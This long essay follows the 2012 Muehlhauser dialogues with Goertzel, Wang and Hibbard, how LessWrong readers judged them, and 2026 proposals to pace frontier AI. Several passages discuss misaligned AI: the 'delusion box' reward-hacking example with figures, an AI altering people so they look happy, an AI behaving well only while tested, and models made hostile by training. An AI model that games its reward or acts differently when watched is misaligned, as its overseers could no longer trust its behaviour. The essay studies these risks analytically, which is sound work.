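On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan counted more than 1,200 signatures, including that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports over 1,300 by early August.

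The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They were worried about AI systems that design their successors faster than people can understand or control them. The reader who defended Wang in 2012 had also said that the time to stop had not come, but the signatories wanted the tools to be ready before it did.

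They also wanted outside help because a company that slows down while its rivals race loses customers and may hardly reduce the danger. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". He also says the break-in forced OpenAI to pause its model training. So companies can stop briefly on their own, even if they can't keep it up for long.

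Amodei went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for slower progress in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that major developers backed the call, though policymakers reacted in different ways. The proposal is close to what Muehlhauser and Salamon had recommended, but Amodei builds AI systems and has a different idea of safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong. Developers need a model before they can do any of this, as Wang expected.

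The essay is less convincing about why such care would be enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

As a small first step, Anthropic promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future AIs more capable. It also delayed its next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

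The mathematician Olle Häggström thought the promise hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he imagines someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who ought to stop but offers to slow to 85. He also supposes that AI needs six more generations of self-improvement to become extremely capable. Fourteen days for each would add 84 days, while the proposed legal wait would add 12 to 18 months. Even the legal wait is short compared with the years or decades that Muehlhauser had hoped to gain by persuading researchers.

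A slowdown can apply to only some AI research. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* argues for speeding up helpful capabilities, such as those that improve human decisions, rather than imposing a blanket ban on advanced research outside an international project. This revives the 2012 idea of changing the order in which technologies are developed, and partly answers Wang's complaint about the harm a ban would do. It depends on separating helpful capabilities from dangerous ones, which is difficult when the same programming skill can be used to repair a system or break into it.

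By early December 2026, Congress was considering three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to the 2012 proposal because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

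The public wanted rules too. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans favoured safety guardrails for AI and 74% said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Someone can want guardrails without wanting slower research, so the poll does not show that most people would support a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence.

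Goertzel was right that the institute's intuitions would not stop AGI research. Fourteen years later, no American law limits how quickly companies may make AI more capable. But he was wrong that only an ironclad argument or hysteria could stop anyone's work. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own after officials judged its capabilities too similar to those that had prompted the earlier restrictions. The government restricted access to finished models rather than research, but it acted because of what the models could do, without waiting for proof that they would cause a catastrophe.

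## Hibbard on political control as the larger danger

Hibbard already accepted that AGI could be disastrous and was working on how to define safe goals for it, so Muehlhauser had less to persuade him of than he had with Goertzel or Wang. But Muehlhauser worried most about an AGI that nobody had managed to give the right goals, while Hibbard worried most about one that did what a few rich and powerful people wanted.

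### A machine that serves its owners

In his letters with Muehlhauser, Hibbard distinguished a technical risk from a political risk. He worried most about an AI that understood exactly what its "wealthy and powerful human masters" wanted and subjugated everyone else on their behalf. He compared the problem with economic stability. Muehlhauser and Salamon had written that achieving it is ultimately a matter of being smart enough. Hibbard replied that people largely know how to do it already, by limiting debt and enforcing honest accounting, but that politics gets in the way.

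Hibbard thought several well-known experts underrated the danger because the only risk they considered was AI escaping human control, which they did not take seriously. He wanted a political movement like those for civil rights and arms control, and asked the institute to work on the political risk too. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, an essay on his university's website, explains his reasoning. Intelligent machines could end the roughly equal distribution of intelligence in society, but people can design the motives of machines, whereas they have to accept the competitive motives humans evolved with.

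Two years later, Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, expressed the political risk as a formula. In his design, an AI predicts how each person would rate a possible future, from 0 to 1, and prefers futures with a high average rating. But its owners could give people unequal weights, for example in proportion to their shares in the system. Suppose it affects ten people, one of whom owns 91% of the shares while the others own 1% each:

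| Future | Main owner's rating | Rating by each of the others | Score with equal weights | Score weighted by shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The main owner gets nearly everything | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.92 |
| Everyone does fairly well | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.62 |

The AI understands all ten people equally well in both cases, but the weights reverse its choice. A complete solution to the technical problem would therefore leave the political problem unsolved. It might even make the political problem worse, since an AI that can be controlled is more useful to a would-be dictator than one that can't.

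This supports Hibbard's claim that the political risk is real, but not his claim that it is the larger one. Most people would consider extinction worse than domination, so domination would be the larger danger only if it were considerably more likely. Hibbard gave no probabilities. One LessWrong reader argued that even an AI built for an exclusive club would spend perhaps 0.001% of its resources on what everyone else wanted, which would still be far better than extinction. That assumes the members care at least a little about outsiders, and Hibbard had pointed out that some groups want to subjugate or exterminate others.

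### Learning values and being moved by them

Hibbard thought Muehlhauser and Salamon were too pessimistic about machines learning human values. People are good at learning the values of those they spend a long time close to, and he expected much more intelligent machines to manage it too. He argued that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn human values.

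Muehlhauser generally agreed, provided that human values are coherent enough to learn, but answered that "capability does not imply motivation". A swindler may understand what a lonely widow wants better than her children do, and use that knowledge to empty her bank account. Muehlhauser thought getting the first superintelligence to learn human values and act on them would be like making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

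Muehlhauser illustrated the problem with the Golem Genie, an all-powerful, literal-minded enforcer from his paper with Helm. The genie announces that it will return in fifty years and demand a utility function, which nobody will be able to change afterward. If nobody has one ready, it will adopt the first logically coherent one that anyone states. The genie is named after the golem of Jewish folklore, which in some stories follows orders too literally.

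When told to maximise pleasure, the genie creates a universe of tiny, endlessly pleased minds. Hibbard replied that reasonable people would not value such a universe, and neither would an AI "implementing an accurate model of human values". But the genie could have an equally accurate model, know that people would hate the result, and create it anyway because its goal is to maximise pleasure. Hibbard's reply assumed that the AI would be motivated to act on human values, but Muehlhauser was asking how to create that motivation.

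Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser returned to the problem in October 2013, when they discussed the institute's strategy with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. In the transcript that MIRI (2014) published, Steinhardt expected an AI to form concepts of the things people care about, if only to predict their behaviour, but he added that nothing would connect those concepts to its actions. Yudkowsky explained why experience corrects beliefs but not goals. An AI that thinks objects fall upwards will make bad predictions and can notice its mistake, whereas an AI with slightly wrong goals has no similar warning because achieving them counts as success by its own standards.

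Yudkowsky also doubted that an AI would form the right concept of human values just by studying people. To win people's agreement, it would need to know everything that makes them say yes, including flattery and tricks, but it would have no reason to separate out what they would want after careful thought. According to the summary by MIRI (2014), Steinhardt, Karnofsky and Amodei thought a category such as "person" was natural even in hard cases, such as a patient with severe brain damage, and Yudkowsky disagreed. If the other three were right, a machine could learn human values fairly easily, as Hibbard expected, but somebody would still have to make it act on them.

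Language models have since learned a great deal about what people value from ordinary text, which supports Hibbard. But in 2025 Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o hostile by training it on insecure code, which supports Muehlhauser. OpenAI's researchers found that a little harmless training can undo such changes, so the model had probably not forgotten what people value. Neither result settles what would motivate a far more capable system.

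### Hibbard's technical answer

Hibbard gave a better reply to Muehlhauser in his technical work than in his letters. It starts from an analogy with language. Linguists had spent generations writing down rules, but programs based on those rules worked poorly, and programs that learned statistically from large amounts of real text did better. Hibbard concluded that people cannot write down their values accurately either, but that a machine could learn them.

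In his book he supported this with an experiment from Muehlhauser and Helm's survey of psychology. Researchers showed men photographs of two women's faces and asked which they preferred, then sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Many of the men happily explained why they had chosen that face.

Someone then has to turn the learned values into a goal. One existing method was reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Muehlhauser told Hibbard that nobody could build a Friendly AI this way, because the machine's goal is the reward itself. This puzzled Hibbard, because Muehlhauser had called AIXI, a reinforcement learner, a milestone. Muehlhauser answered that reinforcement learning was an important advance but unsuitable for Friendly AI. They disagreed less than it seemed, because Hibbard also rejected goals that consist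 only of rewards from outside the machine.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) addresses a failure that Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had described. They imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent choose what it observes, including its own reward. Suppose the maximum reward is 1, honest work earns 0.8 on average, and the agent is 90% sure that the box exists. Using the box is worth at least 0.90 to the agent. Ignoring it is worth at most 0.82, even if honest work would earn the full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box and disregards what happens outside it.

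Hibbard's remedy is to have the agent learn a model of the world from its actions and observations, then calculate utility from the state of that model. He compared this to caring about his dogs. He couldn't see them but believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared about how they were rather than what he could see.

In one of his examples, an agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts a variable in its surroundings. If it keeps watching, it can be sure of the answer on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so it is right 87.5% of the time. If it uses the box to feed itself false observations, it loses track of the variable and is right only half the time, which gives it a reason to avoid using it.

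Hibbard acknowledged that he had given only two examples and had not proved a result for a broad class of agents. His method also requires a description that the agent can match to something in its model. For the goal "John Smith is healthy", the agent has to identify the right man and the right idea of health. "Learn human values and satisfy them" is much harder to match. On 1 May Muehlhauser asked whether infants, people with brain injuries and uploaded minds would count as human, and whose account of "values" the machine should use. He thought people would have to settle large parts of philosophy first.

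Hibbard's 2014 design tries to avoid defining these terms in advance. An observer AI watches people talk to assistants, each of which deals with only one person, and builds a model of the world that includes those people. An acting AI then asks the modelled people to rate possible futures and uses their average rating as its utility function. This provides the link between knowledge and motivation that the letters lacked.

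The acting AI uses ratings from people as they were before it began to act, so it cannot raise its score by changing those people. Hibbard added this protection after finding a flaw in his own 2001 proposal, in which an AI would learn to produce happiness by recognising it in faces, voices and body language. Such an AI might alter people so that they looked happy all the time.

The design still depends on a very accurate model of humanity, and its designers still have to decide whose ratings to include. Hibbard admitted that the design was "extremely intrusive", because the AI has to know everyone well enough to predict what they would think of any future. Whoever controlled the AI would have the kind of power he feared most. The book's title page lists MIRI as one of his affiliations, but he had not adopted the institute's priorities. He believed that researchers would solve the technical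 problems and that the greatest risks were political.

### Slowing AI and persuading researchers

Hibbard objected on practical grounds to Muehlhauser's plan to put safety first. Businesses, investors, politicians, armies and medical researchers had strong reasons to want more capable AI, so he considered a slowdown impossible and thought effort would do more good elsewhere. He added that Muehlhauser would need politics in any case, to slow AI research worldwide and to make developers use a safe design once someone had found one.

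Muehlhauser replied that a slowdown would be very difficult but not impossible. He said governments might treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, but warned that this could start an arms race. He also hoped to persuade the few people who did the most promising AGI research. He cited the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had resigned from the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience, and Leo Szilard, who had moved from physics to molecular biology when he realised the horror of atomic weapons. He also cited Yudkowsky, who had once wanted to bring about the singularity as quickly as possible.

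These examples show that researchers can change their minds, but not that this delays a technology. The Manhattan Project finished the bomb without Rotblat. Szilard is an awkward precedent because he had earlier helped persuade President Roosevelt to take atomic weapons seriously, which helped start the race.

In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky said he had "never held out much hope" that anyone could bring safety results to an AGI project thirty years later, when it was about to destroy the world, and use them to make its AI safe. The project's builders would need to have cared far more about safety from the start than any AI project did at the time. He thought people could reuse parts of a finished AI, but probably could not add a Friendly design on top of the whole system.

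Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser could both be right, because Yudkowsky was talking about a late rescue and Muehlhauser hoped to win researchers over early. But Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could convince the AI field that human values are fragile, meaning that a goal that omits a small part of them may lose nearly everything people care about. Researchers who do not believe this have less reason to delay their work. Karnofsky was more hopeful. He thought the problem was too hard for Yudkowsky's small team, and that the best approach was to convince people in Steinhardt's field that the danger was real and get them to work on it. MIRI edited and paraphrased the transcript, so it is a better guide to the speakers' positions than to their exact words.

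Amodei agreed with Karnofsky that it was relatively easy to get people to take useful action on safety. Amodei later led Anthropic, which illustrates a difficulty with Muehlhauser's plan, because a researcher who accepts the danger may decide to build AI more carefully instead of delaying it.

### Extinction and the end of the dialogue

On 9 May Hibbard summarized his case, arguing that every reasonable person gives human extinction the lowest possible value, so an AI that combined people's values in any of a broad range of ways would do the same. He asked how Muehlhauser could accept this and still expect extinction.

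Muehlhauser disagreed in a reply a month later. Most people think some fates are worse than death, and some, such as the philosopher David Benatar, think it would be better if humanity came to a painless end. A powerful machine that followed its instructions literally could also keep people alive in ways they would hate.

Hibbard changed "lowest" to "nearly lowest" and withdrew the word "broad". He dismissed Benatar's view as an inaccurate expression of human values, since evolution had made people want to survive. Muehlhauser asked whether "human values" then excluded any conclusions people reached through philosophical reflection, and Hibbard did not answer. But an AI that averages ratings does not need to exclude Benatar's view. If one person in a thousand rated extinction at 1 and everyone else rated it at 0, the average would be only 0.001.

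The proposition protects people only from extinction, and only if the AI has their combined values as its goal. Muehlhauser cited the science fiction story "With Folded Hands" as a warning about unintended consequences. In the story, robots ordered to serve people and guard them from harm take away their freedom. Hibbard objected that those robots follow a nine-word rule, not an accurate model of what people value. Muehlhauser then listed other futures that people would hate. In one, an AI keeps them in zoos. In another, an AI leaves out the value of novelty and fills the solar system with tiny minds that repeat a single wonderful experience until the Sun explodes.

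By 27 June Muehlhauser was still unsure how much they disagreed. He was very worried about AI that served a narrow group, but "just as worried" about people who tried to build an altruistic AGI without taking unintended consequences seriously. Hibbard had already attributed their different rankings of these dangers to intuition, and had said he would publish a proven solution to the technical problem if he had one. On 7 July he wrote that they had both expressed their views reasonably clearly and he was happy to end the dialogue for now.

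## How LessWrong readers judged the exchanges

Some LessWrong readers thought less of Goertzel and Wang after reading the exchanges, while others found Wang more convincing than Muehlhauser. The comments also include several good attempts to explain what the two researchers had meant.

### Scores and comments

The Wang dialogue, which Muehlhauser posted on 22 April 2012, had 34 points and 288 comments in a 31 May 2025 copy of an archive page titled *An exercise in really going through with it*. The first Goertzel dialogue has 161 comments, and Hibbard's has 16. Another copy of the site shows 16 points for the second Goertzel dialogue.

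A score is roughly upvotes minus downvotes, so 34 points could mean 34 votes in favour and none against, or 84 in favour and 50 against. The score was ordinary for that week; a post from the next day about singing and dancing in synchrony has 41. Voters gave no reasons. One reader thanked Muehlhauser for "this illuminating exchange" and then argued that Wang was more convincing.

Commenters gave reasons, but many of the 288 comments belong to side conversations about revolutions, how to format a quotation, or whether to address Wang as Doctor or Professor. The readers were also self-selected. Many already shared the institute's views, and Goertzel had just criticised people like them. In his first letter in Muehlhauser and Goertzel, he described the typical person at a LessWrong meetup as very rational but relatively poor at understanding other people. He said that such a person trying to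 become still more rational was like a strong man who can't read but spends his time lifting weights. Muehlhauser agreed that plenty of members should study rationality less and practise social skills more. The comments are therefore a good source of objections but a poor guide to what AI researchers or the public would have thought.

### Readers who thought less of the researchers

A reader of the first dialogue wrote that it had "significantly decreased my probability that Ben Goertzel is a careful thinker" about AI. The reader was baffled by the idea that the Mickey Mouse goal was out of harmony with the Cosmos, and complained that Goertzel had not made his intuitions "precise enough to even be wrong". This complaint is fair to the remark about the Cosmos but not to Goertzel's objection to Cox's theorem, which was precise and largely correct. His belief in psychic phenomena cannot have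 helped him with this audience, and one reader compared it to claiming to have an invisible dragon in the garage.

Another reader had expected AI safety to resemble the Y2K bug, the fault that threatened to confuse computers in the year 2000. The danger seemed so obvious that any group competent enough to do critical work would prevent it. "These interviews have disabused me of that idea," the reader wrote. The reader thought AI researchers were repeating the mistake of the people who asked Charles Babbage whether his calculating machine would give the right answers if someone entered the wrong figures, because the researchers seemed to believe that a machine with the wrong goals would obviously behave well. But Wang had written that nobody could guarantee an AI's good behaviour, and Goertzel planned to start with friendly goals.

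Under the dialogue between Muehlhauser and Wang, a reader called Grognor found the series worthwhile for "lowering my respect for 'mainstream' AI researchers". Grognor thought that Wang's definition of intelligence just restated "optimization process" in fancier words, and that the similarity between building a safe AI and raising a good child had misled Wang. In the first criticism, Grognor overlooks Wang's requirement of limited knowledge and resources. The second criticism is stronger, because a machine may lack a child's inborn sympathies.

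### Readers who found Wang more convincing

The reader who thanked Muehlhauser claimed no expertise and found Wang "way more convincing". The reader said that Wang's arguments were "intuitively clear", while Muehlhauser used phrases such as "manifest convergent instrumental goals" and relied on papers that AGI researchers did not regard highly. The reader accepted that this did not make Wang right, but thought it was a bad sign that the institute could not convince outside experts.

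A second newcomer had the same reaction but then distrusted it, because Wang, a professor, had written as if to somebody who had read a couple of books on the subject. The newcomer had expected a technical discussion that would require reading several textbooks to follow. If the problems were as easy as Wang made them seem, the newcomer joked, "I might try to take over the world myself".

A third reader thought Wang was persuasive because his wording encouraged people to picture an AI as a person. Everyone can imagine a student who gives up a PhD to teach surfing, so it sounds obvious that an AI's goals will change with experience. But the student may have wanted to be happy all along and only changed his mind about how to be happy. The example makes it easy to accept that an AI will change its means, which Muehlhauser never denied, but it doesn't show that the AI will change its final goals.

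Muehlhauser told the first newcomer that he agreed with the two statements by Wang that the newcomer had found most trustworthy. One was that controlling an AI's experience could not guarantee safety, and the other was that people are unlikely to make an AGI safe without knowing how to build one. His agreement with the second is surprising, given his list of problems that people could work on before knowing how to build an AGI. He may have meant that people can start the work early but not finish it, though he did not explain this to Wang.

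### Jargon, links and jokes

Many complaints about Muehlhauser's writing concern a single paragraph, in which he admitted that Friendly AI looked impossible and said this was why Yudkowsky "once proclaimed" that people should shut up and do the impossible. He also linked two ordinary phrases, "wrong question" and "hack away at the edges", to LessWrong posts. One reader found all this "a bit squicky, alienating and potentially condescending".

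Another reader argued that any competent academic knows some questions are wrongheaded, so the link suggested that Muehlhauser thought Wang was "rather dim" and needed to absorb LessWrong's ideas. Defenders replied that Muehlhauser was also writing for the public, and that "wrong question" has a narrower meaning on LessWrong. There it tends to mean a question that goes away once people understand why it seemed meaningful, such as whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody is there to hear it. The critic answered that Wang would have understood the sentence equally well without the link. A long-standing member, whom Muehlhauser did not need to persuade, found the paragraph "wonderfully clear".

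Muehlhauser also wrote in the comments that he wished Wang had read the linked articles, which explained "why his position is misguided". A reader advised Muehlhauser to recommend one or two essential articles at the start, as Wang had done with his own papers, because a busy person who gets five links in an email will probably ignore them all. Wang had told Muehlhauser that he could not access Bostrom's paper on instrumental goals and was guessing at its assumptions, and Muehlhauser promised to email it.

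It is uncertain whether more reading would have changed Wang's mind. One commenter reported that two researchers, one a cognitive scientist, were asked for their reactions and judged Bostrom a "sloppy thinker" and the institute's understanding of AGI naive. Another, who referred to the institute as "we", was dismayed by Wang's low opinion of its arguments and concluded that it had to communicate better. Someone replied that people should first consider the simpler possibility that the institute had "a very bad argument".

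Two of Muehlhauser's remarks also caused trouble. One reader felt that the bird flu comparison was the first passage that was "clearly an attack", though Muehlhauser had tried to prevent that impression. He had also told Wang that only people trained in cognitive science, computer science or mathematics should be allowed to do philosophy. Some readers took this seriously, and one thought he was flattering Wang at philosophers' expense. Muehlhauser explained that he was joking, since he had no such training and was doing philosophy anyway.

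### What Goertzel may have meant

A reader of the first dialogue suspected that the two sides were imagining different machines. LessWrong members, the reader thought, tended to see every AGI as a computer program, while Goertzel saw at least some AGIs as partly like people. The reader imagined a range of designs from AIXI to whole brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a human brain. Goertzel wanted to build something in between, while LessWrong members wanted something with even firmer mathematical foundations than AIXI. The reader complained that LessWrong members assumed, without argument, that Goertzel's kind of AI would not be enough like a person to behave reasonably, and recommended that each side start from the kind of AI the other had in mind.

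This explains much of the argument about Mickey Mouse. Another reader pointed out that Goertzel seemed to regard a mind as a combination of many parts. On that view, if a part that understands physics is joined to others that handle vision, language and social life, it would be "just bizarre" for the result to worship cartoon shapes. Someone else noted that people have interests no one would have predicted from their evolution. An observer who had seen only chimpanzees might have expected their intelligent descendants to invent arranged marriage and boxing with gloves, but not to become hermits or compose music. The example supports Goertzel's view that a mind can outgrow the narrow purposes that shaped it. But it counts against his confidence, because builders who cannot predict an AI's interests cannot rely on those interests being kind.

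A reader of Muehlhauser and Wang suggested that Goertzel's "real point" was that the institute overestimated how bad 95% success would be. If a range of imperfect goals would still turn out well, builders have a larger target to hit. To show why this matters, the reader imagined that Goertzel is a month away from launching an AI that is 80% Friendly, while Yudkowsky has one that is 95% Friendly and expects it to reach 97% in a month and 100% in two. The reader asked whether Yudkowsky should launch his AI today.

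The answer depends on what an imperfect AI is worth. Assume that the first AI launched determines the future:

| Value of an imperfect AI | Launch today | Wait two months, Goertzel on time | Wait two months, Goertzel late |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its Friendliness | 95 | 80 | 100 |
| Nothing unless it is perfect | 0 | 0 | 100 |

In the first case, Yudkowsky should wait only if he is more than 75% sure that Goertzel will miss his date by over a month. In the second, he should wait even if the chance of that is slight, because launching today achieves nothing. Two people who agree on every technical fact could therefore make opposite decisions, and each would think the other was risking everyone's future. Goertzel did say that human values were robust, which fits this reading but does not show that he was right about them. The reader who set out the four-step argument for catastrophe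 thought that goals had to be exactly right.

Some commenters on the second dialogue agreed with Muehlhauser's conclusion but thought Goertzel had exposed a weakness in how Muehlhauser argued for it. One asked Muehlhauser to stop citing the orthogonality thesis, since a critic could answer it by talking about what was likely instead of what was possible. The commenter thought it was enough to say that nobody knew which goals go with very great power, so there was no reason to expect good ones, and anyone who claimed that great power favoured good goals would have to argue for it. Another reader tried, replying that evolution tends to produce large cooperative systems.

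Other readers doubted that anyone would pay for a machine with a silly goal. One agreed that the universe would probably not fill with paperclips, but warned that people might get "a universe full of money, extraordinary stock prices, or high national security". This example improves on both men's because it starts from goals that companies and governments would choose.

Muehlhauser also clarified his claim that a superhuman AGI would invent a way around rules against seeking resources or power. He meant rules that programmers add outside the machine's goals, and he did not think that seeking resources or power would override the goals themselves. A reader answered that Goertzel expected engineers to program machines not to seek them. Muehlhauser and Goertzel therefore disagreed more about how hard it would be to create a machine with such restraint among its goals than about what that machine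 would do.

### Whether Wang's point was about testing

The reader who proposed the 95% interpretation also took seriously Wang's case for experimenting with early AIs. Someone objected that all competent programmers test their work. Another commenter explained that Wang wanted more than ordinary testing, because he expected the results to change the design and even the requirements as the system developed.

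Readers of the dialogue then argued over a comparison with the Boeing 747. One mocked the idea that Friendly AI is such a small target that people must hit it on the first try, arguing that only a tiny share of the possible arrangements of a 747's parts would fly, yet engineers succeeded by testing. A critic answered that with an AI, "the first real test flight will be full of passengers", because an AI, unlike an aircraft, might behave well only while people were testing it. The other side replied that this was a reason to make the tests realistic. The critic agreed that people should test, but not that tests alone could show that an AI was safe.

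A reader called TheOtherDave suggested a compromise. If researchers could prove that a program would need at least 35 minutes to become more capable than a person, they could safely run it for half an hour. A sceptic objected that a prediction based on average progress could fail for an exceptional program, as it would for an artist like Michelangelo, and recommended stopping after a minute at most. The sceptic also doubted that anyone knew how to measure self-improvement. Researchers usually develop a theory by taking measurements, but the sceptic thought that would be too dangerous here. TheOtherDave agreed that the theory had to come first. The compromise therefore requires the kind of theoretical work Muehlhauser wanted, in order to allow the experiments Wang wanted.

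### Whether to trust the experts

Grognor's comment about losing respect started an argument over what readers should conclude when an expert argues poorly. Alexander Kruel, who had sent his own questions to AI researchers, replied that some of these people had studied AI for decades and had "probably thought about everything you know long before you and dismissed it". Grognor saw no reason to re-examine every argument just because other people found the conclusion absurd.

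Grognor also said that a new AGI would be nothing like a human child, and called this claim an "antiprediction". Grognor meant that it should be the default assumption and that it would take a tremendous amount of evidence to show otherwise. A reply under the Muehlhauser-Wang dialogue called this the "huge rift" between LessWrong and more mainstream researchers. Someone who copies the brain's learning methods directly expects the result to start out like a child, and Wang and Goertzel expected an AGI to learn like one even though their designs were very different from brains. The reply added that people can label anything an antiprediction to avoid arguing for it.

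One commenter suggested that when an intelligent, educated person seems to have made a basic mistake, readers should ask whether it really is one. Another gave the best defence of Grognor, arguing that readers already knew most AI researchers rejected the institute's views and should have allowed for that beforehand. They would then expect a researcher to explain what was wrong with those views, and should become more confident in the institute if he could not.

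This reasoning is valid, but how much a reader should learn depends on how likely Wang was to give a full answer. Suppose someone gives the institute a 40% chance of being right, after allowing for the experts' opinion, and then finds Wang's case weak:

| What the reader expected of Wang | Chance of a weak case if the institute is right | Chance if it is wrong | New probability that it is right |
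|---|---|---|---|
| A thorough reply | 80% | 40% | 57% |
| A short reply written in little time | 95% | 90% | 41% |

Kruel thought that Wang's arguments were no worse than Muehlhauser's if one ignored the links. Wang had told Muehlhauser that he did not have time for a detailed review.

Another difficulty is that an expert on building AI may not be an expert on its dangers. One commenter parodied Wang's statement that most AGI researchers did not accept Yudkowsky's approach by saying that most people did not accept cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. The commenter meant that rejection counts as evidence only when it comes from people who know the subject. The parody goes too far, because AGI researchers know more about AI than most people know about cryonics. But few of them had studied the risks, and one reader noted that scientists seldom think about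 the broad philosophical questions in their fields.

Readers also challenged Wang's claim that AGI researchers had not bothered to criticise Friendly AI. One pointed to existing criticisms and argued that even if most researchers had written none, most had not criticised any particular AGI proposal either, including Wang's own NARS. Another guessed that Wang either did not know of the criticisms or would have considered them informal talk. A third blamed the institute's manners and quoted a remark about Goertzel's company, Novamente: "if Novamente should ever cross the finish line, we all die". Such a remark gave the company's staff little reason to work with the institute.

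### Credentials and tone

The argument about experts turned into a quarrel over personal ability, which had no bearing on whether an AI would keep its goals. One reader insisted that Wang was far more intelligent than Muehlhauser and cited his academic record. Another replied that Wang, who finished his first degree in 1983, had had much more time to accomplish things, and that Muehlhauser had never tried to become an academic. A third suggested calling Wang "more accomplished", which was true and less insulting.

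One reader asked people to be civil to Wang, because belittling him would make others less willing to take part. Kruel told Grognor, whom he also called an idiot, that this had already happened. According to him, four AI researchers had emailed to say they regretted engaging with the community and would ignore it from then on because of its members' "belittling attitude".

One reader called this "absolutely unacceptable", and another asked whether the researchers had been complaining about Kruel himself. Somebody defended him, saying that his letter to researchers was respectful. Kruel said he had copied Grognor's style to show what it was like to receive such comments. He did not name the four or quote their emails, so readers could not check his claim. If he was right, the comments were harming the project they discussed, because Muehlhauser hoped to persuade a small number of researchers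 and losing four would be a serious setback.

### The follow-up post of May 2012

On 10 May 2012, a LessWrong member responded to Goertzel's closing observation that both sides had strong intuitions and weak arguments. *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?* proposes that a bystander should estimate how reliable each side's intuitions are and combine their views accordingly. Evidence could include how the intuitions arose, how many people share them and how accurate each person's earlier intuitions were. The debaters could help by providing this evidence, and when making important decisions they could pretend to be bystanders and trust their own intuitions only as much as a bystander would.

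For example, suppose one side puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% and the other at 5%. A bystander who trusts them equally arrives at 50%, and one who gives the pessimists only a tenth of the weight still arrives at 14% (0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 5%). This method therefore supports Goertzel less than his own conclusion that an intuition cannot justify stopping someone else's work. A bystander could find his intuitions much more reliable than the institute's and still consider his project too risky.

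The hard part is deciding how much weight to give each person's intuition. A commenter quoted the economist Robin Hanson on two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. If they disagreed only because they had inherited different temperaments, neither would have any reason to think his own hunch was more accurate. Similarly, if Goertzel was hopeful and Yudkowsky fearful by nature, neither should have trusted his own feelings about AGI more than the other's without some reason to think that his were connected to the facts.

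One reader noted that mathematicians develop good intuitions by working on similar problems for years and seeing where their guesses fail. No one had a working AGI on which to test their intuitions this way. Goertzel had at least tried to build one, but his record was not encouraging. A commenter recalled that Goertzel had run an AGI company with more than 100 employees during the dot-com boom and believed he was close to success when the boom ended in 2001.

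A critic who had also posted as Dmytry thought the institute's intuitions were even worse, because its people communicated well but lacked technical competence, and suggested that they had no degrees. In the comments on *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?*, another member replied that only one of the institute's 11 researchers lacked a degree. The critic answered that only two of the 11, including Yudkowsky, were resident staff, and that the outside associates might not share Yudkowsky's views, since even Goertzel had been associated with the institute. Degrees could show that the researchers understood computer science, but not that they could predict what a superhuman machine would do.

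Other readers thought the debaters could have made better use of arguments. One blamed them for choosing too large a topic and touching on many points instead of checking that they were discussing the same thing. A commenter called Will wanted a third person to translate between them. Will said that a highly upvoted comment wrongly attributed to Goertzel the belief that any AGI would end up friendly to humans. A commenter on the second dialogue made the same mistake, asking how anyone could expect a good upbringing to produce friendliness in "an arbitrary, nonhuman agent".

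Another reader noted that LessWrong members already accepted Goertzel's weaker claim that OpenCog "might" turn out benevolent, if that meant only a probability above zero, but disputed how high the probability was. One commenter doubted that informal arguments could settle such a question for people who had made up their minds. The commenter asked for a proof, or for a program that improved itself even in some narrow way, and wanted to know how the arguments applied to existing systems such as self-driving cars and machine translation.
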